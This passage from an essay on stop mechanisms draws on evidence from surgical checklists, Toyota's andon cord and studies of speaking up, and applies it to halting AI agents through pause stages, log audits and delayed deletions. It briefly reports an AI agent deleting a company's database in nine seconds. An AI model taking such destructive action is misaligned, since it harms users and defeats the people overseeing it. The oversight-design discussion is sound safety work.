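Ontario's patients also started at lower risk. Their death rate before the checklist, 0.71%, was lower than the rate Haynes and colleagues recorded after it. In the four richer hospitals of the 2009 study, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a statistically insignificant change, while in the four poorer ones it fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. But complications fell in the richer hospitals too, from 10.3% to 7.1%, so low starting risk cannot be the whole explanation. Urbach and colleagues may also have missed some complications, because they relied on routine health records, whereas Haynes and colleagues had staff follow each patient.

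The original study had no comparison hospitals, and the staff knew that researchers were watching. Its percentages correspond to about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it, so a few more or fewer deaths would have noticeably changed the size of the effect. The Ontario study also lacked a comparison group, but it was 28 times larger. Its margin of error ran from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything close to a halving of deaths.

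The Norwegian trial suggests that a checklist can prevent complications when staff are trained and use it in earnest. It is much less clear that ordering staff to use one has the same effect. Knight Capital's annual certificate about its trading controls did not prevent its losses, and a regulator that asks AI companies to certify that they have a shutdown procedure could easily get an equally meaningless certificate. A demonstration of a shutdown would be harder to fake.

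### Toyota's cord and the NUMMI plant

Workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull a cord, the andon, to call for help and, if necessary, stop production. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors (GM) opened a joint plant called NUMMI in Fremont, California, on the site of one of GM's worst factories. The new company hired about 85% of its first workers from that factory. John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the plant's launch, writes in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that when GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line, Toyota replied that it would give them "the obligation to stop it".

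A worker who has a problem pulls the cord, and the team leader comes over within the job cycle, the time allowed for one worker's tasks on one car, which is about a minute. The line keeps moving until it reaches a fixed position and stops there only if the team leader has decided to let it. If the two of them solve the problem first, the pull causes almost no disruption.

This arrangement keeps the cost of a false alarm low. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) reports that fully stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. Managers therefore had to trust workers to judge when to pull the cord, and workers had to trust managers not to hold it against them. Helper and Henderson argue that no written contract could list every situation that justified pulling the cord, so the system depended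 on an understanding that both sides expected to last.

Shook reports that absenteeism at Fremont fell from more than 20% to a steady 2%, and that within a year the plant's quality went from the worst in GM to the best. But Toyota changed nearly everything at once. It also sent supervisors to Japan for training, organised workers into teams and promised to lay people off only as a last resort. Nobody can tell from NUMMI how much of the improvement came from the cord.

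At GM's older plants, by contrast, "the line could never stop," according to *NUMMI 2015* (2015), a rebroadcast of an account by the radio programme This American Life. Managers reasoned that workers would stop it constantly to get a free break (extracts in inks' *NUMMI*, 2018). Workers therefore sent faulty cars down the line, others fitted more parts over the faults, and hundreds of unfinished cars piled up outside.

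For years, GM's attempts to copy NUMMI mostly failed. Helper and Henderson quote a consultant's story about a vice president who ordered a manager to photograph "every square inch" of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. At the Van Nuys plant near Los Angeles, workers were not sent to Japan for training and distrusted the new system from the start. "The lack of receptiveness to change was so deep," recalled Larry Spiegel, who had come from NUMMI to help introduce it (quoted in Lean Blog, 2015). *Faster Better Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing* blames GM's managers, who tried to bully employees into trusting them and set Van Nuys to compete against another plant.

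Managers can make a stop device useless without removing it, as Shook saw in 1995 at a plant near Detroit owned by one of the three big American carmakers. He watched a worker attach the wrong part to a car and realise his mistake as the car moved away. A red button about 30 paces off would have shut down the whole line and brought a supervisor, but Shook thought the worker would not have liked the supervisor's "help". The worker did not press the button, and nobody else ever found out. He had the means to stop the line and apparently the authority, but he also had good reason not to stop it.

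Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the stop cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week, according to much-quoted press figures reported in Lean Blog (2007). The plants may have differed in size and in what they counted as a pull, and a plant with fewer problems would need fewer pulls. But these differences would have to be very large to explain a thousandfold gap.

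All this is weak evidence that a stop cord prevents harm. It consists of an insider's memoir, interviews given decades later and two numbers from the press. In *What Do Managers Do?*, Gibbons and Henderson describe one of the larger studies, a survey for which researchers approached 90 car plants in 16 countries. It found that teamwork, training and similar practices were associated with higher productivity and quality. Gibbons and Henderson caution that companies do not adopt such practices at random, so a well-managed company may have both the practices and the quality for some other reason. The survey also measured bundles of practices rather than the cord.

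Some people who knew the shop floor reject the admiring account entirely. Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* called the programme a "hack job" and argued that Toyota's methods made jobs more repetitive and wore out workers' bodies. This criticism suggests that a company can invite workers to report defects in its cars while showing much less interest in how the work affects them, but it does not show that the cord failed to catch faults.

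### Speaking up

Edmondson's 1996 study, in which nurses contrasted their managers' reactions to drug errors, covered eight units at two hospitals. Units with more approachable managers had more detected errors, although she had expected better-led units to make fewer. A colleague who did not know the error figures visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the number of errors found. Edmondson concluded that staff in the open units were probably more willing to reveal errors, not more careless.

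The study covered only eight units and could not establish how many errors went undetected. But it exposed a problem with judging safety by counting reports. Suppose one team makes 10 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 20 and reports 20%. The first team files eight reports and the second files four, so a manager who looks only at the totals will praise the more dangerous team. If the manager then rewards low totals, the first team will learn to report less.

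A randomised experiment gives better evidence that a leader's behaviour affects whether people speak up. Salazar and colleagues (2014) had 55 medical students assist a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to ask questions and discouraged others, and later told each of them to do something plainly wrong. Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 (82%) questioned the instruction, compared with eight of the 27 discouraged students (30%).

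The students were randomly assigned to treatments, so the surgeon's manner almost certainly caused most of this gap. The experiment had no neutral group, so it does not show how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. The students were also beginners in a simulation and had little to lose. A mid-career engineer with a mortgage and unvested shares has more at stake, and may be influenced less by a few friendly words from a manager than by what happened to the last person who objected.

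### What transfers to AI agents

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of these practices in an AI company or in a software team that uses agents. The study by He and colleagues of the firm that doubled its engineers' output comes closest, but it did not compare ways of reviewing incidents or halting agents. AI companies that want to follow the best research would have to rely on evidence from operating rooms and car plants for the next few years.

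The findings about people should apply fairly well to AI companies, where an on-call responder is as likely as a medical student to notice how a superior reacts to questions. AI companies can also measure honest reporting more easily than hospitals can, because an agent's actions usually leave logs. A company can search the logs for misbehaviour that staff could have seen and calculate what share of it anyone reported. A rising share would be a good sign even if the number of reports also rose. The calculation would be rough because searches can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search of its old transcripts did, but it would be much better than counting reports alone.

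Debriefs transfer less well to AI companies because they work best when people repeat a similar task, and these companies replace their models every few months. Lessons about one model's behaviour may be out of date by the next incident, although organisational lessons, such as who was unreachable on a Sunday, will probably still apply. Companies could create the repetition by practising. A team that halted a harmless agent every month and spent 18 minutes discussing how it went would be doing something close to what Tannenbaum and Cerasoli measured.

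Speed limits the value of a stop cord most. A person can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until the harm is irreversible.

Toyota designed its line so that this condition usually holds. A car takes about a minute to pass through each worker's station, the team leader is a few steps away, and people can still correct a wrong part several stations later. Agents' work is not paced to give people time to respond. A 30-minute rule like OpenAI's can help against an agent that works for hours, but no responder could have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

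Better alerts and clearer stop authority may shorten the time a person needs to stop an agent, but that will always be at least several seconds, and usually minutes. For fast and destructive actions, companies have to delay the damage, as Railway did when it made deletions wait 48 hours. A limit on how many records an agent may change in an hour also gives people time to notice a mistake while most of the data is still intact.

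The other option is an agent that pauses automatically. Toyota's fixed stopping position is a better model for this than the cord. A company could divide an agent's work into stages that each end at a point where it is safe to pause. If a monitor or an employee had raised a concern, ordinary software would hold the agent at the end of the stage until a responder cleared it, so the agent would wait even if the responder were asleep. This would avoid the danger of an abrupt stop. The stages would have to be short, because an agent could do a great deal of damage before the end of a long one.

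Pauses of this kind would interrupt a lot of harmless work, so companies would have to limit the disruption, as Toyota did by letting team leaders resolve a cord pull within a minute. If software saves an agent's progress at each stage, a needless pause delays the run but doesn't lose it. Frequent pauses would also reveal faults in the mechanism. A plant with 2,000 pulls a week would discover a broken cord the same day. OpenAI discovered that its automatic shutdown did not work when it needed the shutdown on 20 September.
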